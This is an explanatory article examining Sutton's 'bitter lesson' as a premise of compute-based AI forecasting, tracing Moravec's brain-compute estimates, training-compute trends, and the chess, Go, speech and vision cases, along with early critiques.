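# Sutton's bitter lesson as a premise of compute-based AI forecasting

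## Forecasting AI from computing power before 2019

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, claimed that throughout the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computation have in the long run beaten methods that researchers build on human knowledge. People who use the growth of computing power to forecast when advanced AI will arrive rely on a similar premise, that extra computation is the main thing that improves AI. If so, computing power roughly tracks AI progress, and forecasters can project its growth to estimate an arrival date.

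Sutton's claim could be true without supporting a particular date for AI. People were predicting such dates from hardware trends long before his essay, going back at least to Hans Moravec in the 1970s, then a young roboticist at Stanford. Moravec's critics raised many of the later objections almost at once.

### The basic terms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying 3.1 by 0.2. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second, though Moravec's generation used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

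A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, with adjustable strengths (the weights) on the connections between them. AlexNet, a network from 2012, takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a label such as "leopard". During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights using examples. Running the network means giving the trained network a new photograph. Training takes far more computation than labelling one photograph. According to figures in *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis by OpenAI, a company that trains large networks, AlexNet needs about 1.5 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) to label one picture. Its makers trained it on 1.2 million pictures, using each one ninety times. Training on a picture takes about three times as much computation as labelling it, because the algorithm also has to work out how to change the weights. Training AlexNet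 therefore took a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP, as much as labelling some 320 million photographs.

Search and learning are general methods, which means they are not specific to one domain and get better with more compute. Search means trying many possibilities and keeping the best, and learning means improving from examples. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used an example of each to show what faster machines had made possible. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The first good programs for reading printed text, at the end of the 1980s, used built-in knowledge in the form of handmade detectors for parts of letters, while later ones learned the letters from samples.

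Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system favour some generalisations from its data over others. Given the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), a system that can fit only straight lines will predict 8 for 4, but if it can fit any curve, the data don't determine its prediction. Symbolic structure means explicit rules, variables or programs that a system manipulates. For example, the rule a + b = b + a holds for all numbers, including those that weren't in the system's data.

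### A million times too weak

In the early 1970s, Moravec was trying to implement stereo vision on a PDP-10 mainframe, but the machine was far too slow. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) blamed much of AI's disappointing progress on this lack of computing power. Using two methods, he estimated that the brain was about a million times more powerful than the computer.

Moravec based one estimate on vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles some ten images a second. He assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina and is a thousand layers of neurons deep, with each layer applying one simple operation, such as picking out edges, to the whole picture. Human vision would then perform 10,000 operations a second on million-pixel images. A PDP-10 running tightly hand-coded software took 160 seconds to perform one such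 operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower. Moravec was willing to cut that factor to 100,000 because a flexible computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

The other estimate treated the brain as 40 billion switches, assuming that each neuron is either firing or silent and can change state once a millisecond. On those assumptions, the brain processes 40 × 10^12 bits a second, again about a million times his figure for the PDP-10.

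The price of electronic functions had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected cheap microprocessors to bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold fall in the five after that. A million dollars bought about a thousand small computers in 1976, and he expected it to buy the equivalent of a million of them ten years later, enough computing power to match a brain. He argued that software could be left for later, as in flight, where even a shingle will fly with a strong enough engine and engineers can refine the wing once they have something in the air.

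*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a set of notes dated 29 May 1976, survives among the computer files of John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of the field, who very probably wrote it. The commenter doubted that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the computing power. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, though he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. He also calculated that if full vision takes a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 could process one picture in 160,000 seconds and the newer KL-10 in 32,000, about nine hours. Anyone who had the brute-force program could therefore demonstrate it on machines already available.

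This is a good objection. Slow computers would explain why a program takes nine hours to process a picture, but not why there is no program. But Moravec's essay contains a reply. Researchers find programs by trying out rival schemes, and they will not try many if each picture takes nine hours. On this view, compute is needed both to discover the right program and to run it, but Moravec's forecasts quantify only the compute needed to run it.

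### From the retina to the 2020s

By 1998 Moravec had rebuilt the estimate around the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job robot vision programs could roughly reproduce. The calculation has three steps:

1. The retina reports edges and motion at a million points, about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
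3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to evaluate a chess position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec suggested that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would fit the near-even match. The check is weak because nobody had measured what share of the brain a chess champion can use, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible.

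To predict a date, Moravec needed a price as well as a speed. The supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his target of 100 million MIPS, but he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Extrapolating from this trend, he expected cheap machines to reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s, and home computers to do so before 2030.

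If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in the brain figure moves the forecast date by only five years. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg counted signals between columns of cortical cells and got 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's number, which would add ten years. Scaling up from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume would lower Moravec's estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, because the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. (Sandberg wrote that the estimate would rise, apparently by mistake.) The central estimate that forecasters used in 2020, 10^15 FLOP per second, is about ten times Moravec's.

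His own figures moved about too. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out how:

| Period | Operations per second for a brain | Basis | Hardware he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10^12 | switching in neurons | a crash programme on the scale of Apollo, in about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | no new figure | | a supercomputer, in about 20 years, given the effort of a weapons laboratory |
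| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | retina, scaled by neuron count | a $10,000 computer, by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | retina, scaled by volume | a $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |

The predicted date slipped by some 45 years in about 25 years, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, cited this record against later forecasts of the same type. The estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold, but that explains only part of the slip. Most of it comes from a change in the assumed buyer, from a government with billions to spend to a household.

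Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, brought this sort of forecast to a much larger audience. He kept the same forecasting rule and mainly added a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that the exponential growth of computing began before the microchip and will continue after it, as one technology replaces another. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that Kurzweil and others of his school estimated the brain's computing power, tracked the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI once enough computing power to match the brain cost $10,000 or $1,000. Most of their predicted dates fell between 2010 and 2030.

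### The cost of finding the program

Cotra argues that these forecasts underestimated how much computation it would take to find the program, without which a computer able to run a human brain is of no use. Training can take far more computation than running the finished program. By the AlexNet calculation above, a machine just fast enough to label one photograph a second would need about ten years to do the training.

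Moravec considered training in the 1998 paper, where he imagined large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would work through the training data once and pass the result to every copy. But he based his forecast date on the price of the robot's smaller computer.

His evidence that AI progress depends on hardware was historical. He argued that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, because computers got cheaper but budgets shrank and were split among more groups, and that the field "marked time" as a result. After 1990 the power doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. Chess programs, which had access to the largest computers thanks to sponsors, had improved throughout.

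Hanson replied that Moravec had drawn his examples from only one kind of problem. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they thought processor speed limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs failed for lack of knowledge. Progress that tracks hardware in the first group is little evidence about the second. Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, listed what he thought speed would not supply, such as ways to represent complex knowledge, time and space, and called speed just one necessary condition. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs vast amounts of both computation and accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether gathering all that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held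 that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

Moravec then tried a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer and the price of computing halves every year. Full AI arrives in year 20, when an ordinary workstation reaches 10^8 MIPS. If all but ten researchers are fired and the money saved buys hardware for the rest, they have the same computing power in year 14. Moravec did not believe the second case, because ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how that number depends on machines and people. The closest Moravec came to such a quantity was an upper limit from biology. He estimated that evolution had produced intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, and that engineers had already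 repeated much of its progress. He never converted this limit into computing power, so it could not change the forecast date.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) considered ways of creating the software as well as estimates of the brain's processing power. He still reached a date close to Moravec's, arguing that superhuman AI would come within the first third of the 21st century.

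### Sutton's own forecast

In his slides *Creating Human-level AI*, from about four years before his essay, Sutton gave what he called an educated guess of a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it never comes. The slides are undated, but they are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which held its *AI conference* (2015) in San Juan, Puerto Rico, that January, and most of the conference's speakers posted their talks.

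Moravec's 1998 hardware chart comes right after the probabilities, under the title "The computational megatrend", with a note that computer power per $1,000 doubles every 18 months. Hardware is therefore the background to the forecast, but it seems unlikely to be the basis of a calculation, since the slides don't estimate the brain's power or show the curve crossing a threshold. According to Synced's *Research Talk Review* (2017), a report on a later talk, Sutton credited hardware with at least half of the progress in AI. The report also gives 40% for 2040, while the slides give 50%; he may have changed his mind, or the reporter may have misrecorded the number.

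Sutton had already made much of the later essay's argument by contrasting "design", in which people engineer a system according to their intuitions about how intelligence works, with "meta-design", in which they supply only general principles and leave the rest to computation and data. He wrote that design had always been more appealing in the short run and meta-design more successful in the long run. Yet his plan for building human-level AI depended on "solving a key technical problem", finding a better way for a system to learn as it goes along from behaviour other than its own current policy, so his belief in general methods did not imply that all the necessary ones already existed.

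The slides also include a forecast of when a computer would become world champion at Go. Sutton showed the strength of the best Go programs rising steadily since the mid-2000s, when programmers adopted a search method based on random sampling, and a projection of this trend put a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which added neural networks to the search, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. The forecast was right about the general direction but eight years too late, because it was based on one family of programs and a stronger one was developed.

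### Training compute in 2018

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the total compute used to train individual well-known systems, whereas Moravec had tracked the computing speed that $1,000 buys. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and that it had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Moore's law for computer chips, usually stated as a doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase.

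"AI and Compute" estimated training computation in two ways. If a paper described its network in enough detail, it counted the operations directly, as in the AlexNet example. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. The estimates aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the 300,000-fold growth it reported.

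In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years until 2012. The addendum recommends Moravec's account of the thirty lost years, although the two histories differ somewhat. Moravec described a freeze in computing power, while OpenAI found that slumps in AI funding had little effect on the compute in its sample. This may be because Moravec plotted the speed of a typical laboratory's computer, while OpenAI plotted the total compute used for a few notable learning systems.

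Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth after 2012. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and spending reaches its limit sooner than miniaturisation does. By OpenAI's figures, the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. If costs had risen tenfold a year along with compute, a single training run would have used up the world's annual hardware budget in between five and six years. OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years". Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long such growth could continue.

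Amodei and Hernandez didn't say how much compute human-level AI would require, so their trend alone doesn't give a date for it. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, a later study with about ten times as much data, found a longer doubling time, closer to six months. A millionfold increase takes ten years at that rate, compared with less than six at OpenAI's.

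## Sutton's 2019 essay and its four historical cases

Sutton posted his essay on his personal website on 13 March 2019. It is a little over a thousand words long and has no data, equations or references, so most of the evidence for it has to come from other people's accounts of the systems it mentions.

### The argument

Sutton (2019) observed in *The Bitter Lesson* that most AI researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, which is nearly true over a single project. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the rate in Sutton's slides, it grows fourfold during a three-year project but about 10,000-fold over twenty years. A researcher who needs results by the end of the project can do little except build in what people already know about the domain. Sutton argued that over the longer period this effort matters little compared with the extra computation.

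Sutton's argument needs the premise that knowledge-based methods gain less than general ones from each increase in compute. Without it, falling computing costs would not show that general methods eventually win, since a chess program full of expert knowledge also runs faster on a faster machine and could keep its lead forever. Sutton granted that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but thought that they tend to in practice, because time spent on one is unavailable for the other, researchers become psychologically committed to one approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

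A made-up example shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose a program built on expert knowledge starts 500 rating points ahead of a rival that uses general methods, but gains only 140 points from every tenfold increase in compute while the rival gains 240. The rival catches up once compute has grown 100,000-fold, which takes about 25 years if compute doubles every 18 months. If the rival gains only 190 points per tenfold increase, catching up takes about 50 years, and if both programs gain equally, it never catches up.

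Sutton described the history of AI as a pattern with four parts:

1. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

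Sutton called the lesson bitter because the losing approach is the one researchers prefer. He advised building in only "meta-methods", meaning methods that let a system discover things for itself, and leaving out what people have already discovered.

### Four claims in one essay

The essay combines a historical claim, a causal claim, a prescription and a claim about minds, and these could be true or false separately.

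Sutton says the four-part pattern occurred in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributes it to Moore's law, or more generally to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which he calls the "ultimate reason". The pattern could be real but have a different main cause, such as larger datasets or better learning algorithms. In that case, a forecaster who extrapolated computing power would be extrapolating the wrong quantity.

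The prescription for what researchers should do next follows from the history only if the supply of computation keeps growing, either because it gets cheaper or because people spend more on it.

Sutton also defended the prescription by claiming that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. This claim doesn't depend on Moore's law. If he is right, people would fail to build a mind by hand even if computers never improved again, though general methods might then fail too, for lack of compute. The four cases offer little support for the claim, because a program that plays chess or labels photographs contains very little of what a mind contains.

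### Chess

Sutton wrote that massive, deep search defeated Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had relied on human understanding of the game. He said they objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play. Some paper titles in *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, the proceedings of a 1997 AAAI workshop, fit his account, such as "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough", but they don't show how widespread the dismay was.

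A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and evaluates the positions it reaches. The number of positions grows quickly as it looks further ahead. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn, where looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six turns ahead means a million. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, set out to search deeper by using faster hardware. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine comparable to Belle, a leading chess computer of the early 1980s, ran about a thousand times faster.

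This supports Sutton, but Deep Blue's designers also put a great deal of chess knowledge into it. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes two versions of the machine. The earlier one searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. The later one averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches and won 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Between the matches, the team more than doubled the number of chess chips, to 480. But the team concluded that the machine already searched well enough, and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function.

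That function added up values for about 8,000 features of a position, compared with 6,400 in 1996. People had created and weighted most of them by hand, some in response to specific problems in the games Kasparov had won. For example, a rook is usually worth less when one of its own pawns blocks its path. The designers gave a blocked path about half the value of a clear one if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and they considered this feature critical in the second game of the rematch. Grandmasters also wrote an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games steered the machine towards moves played in those games.

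Thompson and colleagues quote the team's rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in speed adds 200 points to a chess player's Elo rating. By that rule, going from about 75 million to 126 million positions a second would add about 45 points. This seems too little to turn a 4–2 defeat into a win, although six games are far too few to measure such a difference.

Deep Blue is also an exception to Sutton's view that knowledge and computation conflict. In an ordinary chess program, each new feature takes time to compute, which slows the search. Deep Blue's chips evaluated a position in a fixed time however many features they checked, so the designers could add knowledge without losing speed. They had abandoned the attempt to imitate human players by considering only a few promising moves. But they made the search go deeper along forcing sequences after a strong correspondence player beat one of their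 earlier machines by calculating further ahead.

Chess has come to fit Sutton's pattern better since 1997. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, with no human games and no chess knowledge beyond the rules. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, it won 155 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, the leading conventional program. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its learned evaluation had replaced much of the deep search as well as the handmade features. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and had removed the last of the handwritten evaluation by 2024.

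To examine how much of the improvement in computer chess was due to compute, Thompson and colleagues assembled a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, over which the computing power the programs used grew by a factor of 10^8. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. They attribute the remaining 12% to other factors, including algorithmic improvements that didn't depend on computing power.

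This probably gives compute too much credit. Hardware and software both improved over the period, so any software improvement that kept pace with hardware appears in the figures as an effect of compute. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study that found a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. Old programs also play much better on modern machines. Either better software or better hardware could have produced a program of Kasparov's strength, so it makes little sense to look for a single correct way to divide the credit between them.

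### Go

According to Sutton, Go followed the same pattern as chess twenty years later. Researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and this work proved "irrelevant, or worse" once they applied search effectively at scale. He added that learning from self-play was important because it gave programs a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

Go offers many more moves than chess: after one move by each player, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in about 130,000. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, used two neural networks to narrow its search. DeepMind trained one to suggest moves, first on about 30 million positions from human games and then through self-play. It trained the other on self-play games to estimate who would win. Human knowledge therefore entered AlphaGo mainly as examples, though its designers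 also gave the networks some handmade descriptions of the board, such as whether a stone could escape capture.

In 2017 DeepMind removed both the human games and the handmade descriptions. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a later version that had won 60 online games in a row against professionals.

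DeepMind also trained a network on human games for comparison. The human-trained network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one overtook it in playing strength within a day. This is the best evidence in the four cases for Sutton's claim that human knowledge helps early and then becomes a limit. The two networks had the same design, so comparing them isolates the effect of the human games much better than comparing programs built decades apart.

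AlphaGo Zero still relied heavily on its designers. They gave it the rules of Go, which let it simulate games perfectly and determine each result with certainty. They also built in the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, and they chose the search method and network architecture.

Training AlphaGo Zero took an enormous amount of computation, but playing took less than it had for the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while the earlier version used 48. DeepMind also found that a newer type of network, which made it practical to train many more layers, added over 600 Elo points, and that merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. Thompson and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of 246 Elo points in Go. At that rate, the two design changes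 together match the gain from increasing compute by nearly five orders of magnitude. This conversion is rough because the ratings come from different sets of opponents, and the newer network was deeper and so used more computation for each position.

### Speech recognition

The speech case concerns a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded from 1971 to 1976. Sutton described a competition in which newer statistical methods that "did much more computation" beat methods that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical methods did win over the following decades, but his account of the programme itself is misleading.

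The statistical entrant was Dragon, which James Baker built at Carnegie Mellon University. It used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a hidden sequence of states, such as the successive sounds in a sentence. Each state depends only on the one before it and produces measurable sound with some probability. The program looks for the hidden sequence that best explains the recording. Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, did this by repeating one calculation:

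score(t, j) = the largest value, over all states i, of score(t − 1, i) × P(j follows i) × P(sound at time t | the speaker moves from i to j)

Suppose two states could lead to j. The first has a score of 0.02 and is followed by j with probability 0.1, while the second has a score of 0.01 and is followed by j with probability 0.5. If the probability of the sound is 0.4 in both cases, the products are 0.0008 and 0.002, so the program keeps the path through the second state and drops the other. By doing this for every state at every moment, it finds the best path without listing every possible one.

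Dragon correctly identified 83% of words, while Hearsay-I, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system built from separate knowledge modules, had a word error rate of 45%. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Dragon was also about 5 to 10 times slower. By Baker's formula, Dragon took about 180 times as long as an utterance lasted to process it on the largest task, which had a vocabulary of only 194 words. This fits Sutton's description of a general method that performs better by using more computation. But Baker still supplied a phonetic dictionary and a grammar for each task, so only the way Dragon combined and searched this knowledge was general.

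Dragon, first demonstrated in 1974, was an intermediate system, and the programme's clear winner in 1976 was Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes how he compared the design choices in Hearsay-I and Dragon and combined what worked. He kept Dragon's single network but removed its transition probabilities, the P(j follows i) in Baker's formula. He also had the program follow only a few of the best paths. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reproduce the results for the final systems:

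| System | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 |
| SDC's system | 76% | 92 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 |

Harpy, the winner, used the least computation. But HWIM and the system from the company SDC had harder tests, because their grammars allowed several times as many possible words at each point. Harpy and Hearsay-II are directly comparable on one task, and Harpy was faster and more accurate on it.

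Harpy contained a lot of human knowledge. Its makers wrote a grammar, graphs of how people pronounce each word, and rules for how sounds change where words meet. A program then spent 13 hours compiling these into a network of 15,000 nodes. Erman and colleagues thought that Harpy did better than Hearsay-II partly because the compiled network let it search more of the possibilities before discarding any, which is close to Sutton's explanation. But they also credited its better rules for sounds where words meet. It also helped that test runs needed little computing, because the team could debug and tune Harpy much more thoroughly. As Moravec had argued in 1976, faster computing helps researchers find a good program as well as run it. Reddy, who led the speech work at Carnegie Mellon, drew almost the opposite conclusion from Sutton. He called speech one of the few examples in AI where adding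 knowledge had made a system faster as well as more accurate.

Statistical methods prevailed later, and much of the work took place outside the DARPA programme. In 1975 Baker listed only two other systems with explicit statistical models. One was at IBM, where researchers aimed to rely much less on a restricted grammar or subject. According to KubeDojo's online history, *The DARPA SUR Program*, IBM's Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer published an influential account of their approach in 1983, and DARPA resumed funding in the mid-1980s with shared evaluations. It also quotes Mercer's 1985 remark that "There is no data like more data". Programs could use recorded speech to estimate probabilities that people would otherwise have had to guess, so the growth of data is a second explanation for the change, alongside cheaper computing. Handmade pronunciation dictionaries remained common for decades, even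 after neural networks began to replace the older statistical models of sound around 2010.

### Computer vision

In his paragraph on vision, the shortest of the four, Sutton wrote that early researchers looked for edges, generalized cylinders (solid shapes made by sweeping a cross-section along an axis) or SIFT features, and that "today all this is discarded".

SIFT, which David Lowe published in 1999, finds distinctive points in a picture and describes the area around each one by the directions in which brightness changes. Lowe chose this description because it stays much the same when an object moves, turns or changes size. A typical recognition system of the 2000s counted how often different kinds of SIFT features occurred and used learning only in its last stage, to train a classifier on the counts.

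A convolutional network learns the features too. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter applies the same weights everywhere, so one that responds to a vertical edge in one corner also responds to it in the others. Training determines which pattern each filter responds to. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories, the top five guesses of AlexNet, a convolutional network, missed the right category 15.3% of the time. The runner-up, which used handmade features, missed it 26.2% of the time.

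In his slides *Engineering AI vs. Science AI* (2023), the vision researcher Alexei Efros estimated that deep learning had made 80% of the field's papers from before 2013 obsolete. He also described an earlier upheaval, in the 2000s, when work on recognition displaced work on geometry at the main conferences. Handmade features did not disappear completely, however. When Sutton wrote, programs that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs still commonly used SIFT to match points between pictures.

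Sutton acknowledged that modern vision networks have convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" built in. This is awkward for his advice against building in symmetries, because convolution assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Critics soon pointed this out. One could defend Sutton by saying that this assumption is much weaker than a theory of cylinders, and that it saves computation instead of consuming it. But the essay gives no rule for deciding which assumptions to build in.

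Compute was necessary for AlexNet, but it doesn't explain the result by itself. Researchers had been training convolutional networks to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s. By 2012 they also had the hand-labelled ImageNet photographs and better techniques for training deep networks. Efros described the data sets of this period as the product of huge, multi-year efforts by many people, and said he had been urging the field to focus on data for 25 years.

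The amount of data a network needs may also depend on how researchers represent the world to it. Brown University (2026) accepted in a laboratory blog post that the bitter lesson had been true in vision for some time, but noted that systems trained on three-dimensional data seem to need far fewer examples. TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects, learned from fewer than a million examples. According to the post, this apparent efficiency still needs proper measurement. If measurement confirms it, a human decision about the form of the data would save a good deal of computation.

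### How far the cases generalise

Sutton introduced his cases as some of the most prominent and gave no rule for choosing them. They overlap heavily with the examples Moravec used in 1998, so Hanson's objection to Moravec applies here too. All four come from fields where people already expected processing power to matter. The fields also suit search and learning. The games have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much practice as its computing budget allows. In speech and vision, people can collect many examples and easily check the answers. The cases are weaker evidence about domains where examples are scarce or success is hard to judge.

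The start and end dates of the stories also matter. Erman and colleagues, writing soon after the DARPA programme, described the opposite order, in which researchers first tried general problem-solving methods, such as those of the program GPS, and then had more success with systems that contained extensive knowledge, such as Mycin, which advised doctors on infections. Sutton could reply that this was the short-term gain his pattern predicts. But he set no limit on how long the short term can last, so a defender can call any knowledge-based system's success short-term, however long it has lasted.

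Choosing cases by looking back from famous successes also introduces survivorship bias. Such cases include the general methods that succeeded and the handmade methods they replaced, but leave out general methods that received more computing power and still failed. A fair test would list competing methods of both kinds before anyone knew the winner and follow them as compute grew.

Nobody seems to have done this across AI as a whole, though two studies examine parts of the question. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) covers two decades of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. It used language models to rate titles and abstracts by how well they matched the principles of Sutton's essay, and found a significant trend towards general-purpose learning algorithms and greater use of computation. This is good evidence that the field changed direction, but weaker evidence of why,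 since researchers may adopt an approach because it works better, because reviewers favour it or because the software is easy to use. Abstracts also tend to focus on what is new, and may leave out assumptions that everyone in the field already builds in.

Thompson and colleagues measured performance directly in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the improvement across the five areas. A tenfold increase in compute made three-day weather forecasts more accurate by a third of a degree. At the oil company BP, the same increase was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of successful wells.

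These results support the importance of compute much more than they support Sutton's contrast between computation and knowledge. Traditional weather forecasting, for example, solves physical equations for the atmosphere on a fine grid. Those equations are human knowledge built into the method, and faster computers let forecasters make better use of them. The study also relates compute to performance within each field but doesn't compare handmade methods with general ones. Nor are the fields a random sample, since the researchers chose them partly because they were economically important or well-known tests of computing.

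In all five fields, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. Thompson and colleagues warn that as Moore's law weakens, each further step will cost many times more than the last, and progress may slow because people will not pay for it. Sutton's causal claim depends on the cost of computing continuing to fall exponentially, but he gives no argument in the essay that it will.

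### What the essay leaves open

In the essay, Sutton does not give a date for human-level AI, estimate how much compute it would take, or recommend an architecture. He presents deep learning as the latest step in speech and vision, but his general advice covers any search or learning method that keeps improving with more computation. He later denied that large language models are a good example of what he meant.

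Even for games as similar as chess and Go, knowing when a computer won at one does little to predict when a computer will win at the other. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that increase takes about 19 years, which matches the gap between the two matches. But in 1997 nobody knew that the factor would be 7,500. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist, told the *New York Times* that year that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". The game didn't require a fixed 7,500-fold increase either, since the year after AlphaGo's win, AlphaGo Zero played far better with a twelfth as many chips.

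## The first replies, 2019 and 2020

Sutton's essay drew replies within days. Most critics accepted that computation had mattered a great deal in his four cases, but objected that the winning systems still contained plenty of human knowledge. Some also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper.

### Where the human effort went

About a week after Sutton's post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that machine learning had moved human effort elsewhere without removing it. People still design a network and a training procedure for each problem, and still collect and label the examples.

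One of Brooks's examples is a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a network trained for autonomous driving classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. A camera's pixel values depend on both the lighting and the object's colour, and Brooks thought tens of millions of training pictures were too few for a network to learn how these are related. Engineers could collect more pictures, but he considered this "just as much building knowledge in" as designing a stage that corrects for the lighting.

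That seems too strong. Labelling a photograph only requires recognising a stop sign, while designing the correcting stage requires working out how recognition under changing light is possible. Thousands of people can label photographs in parallel even if nobody can design that stage. Sutton's complaint was about the design work, so a shift of effort from theory to labelling is roughly what he would have predicted. But Brooks had a point when he asked researchers to count the total cost of a solution, because a forecast that counts only computation leaves out the cost of the data.

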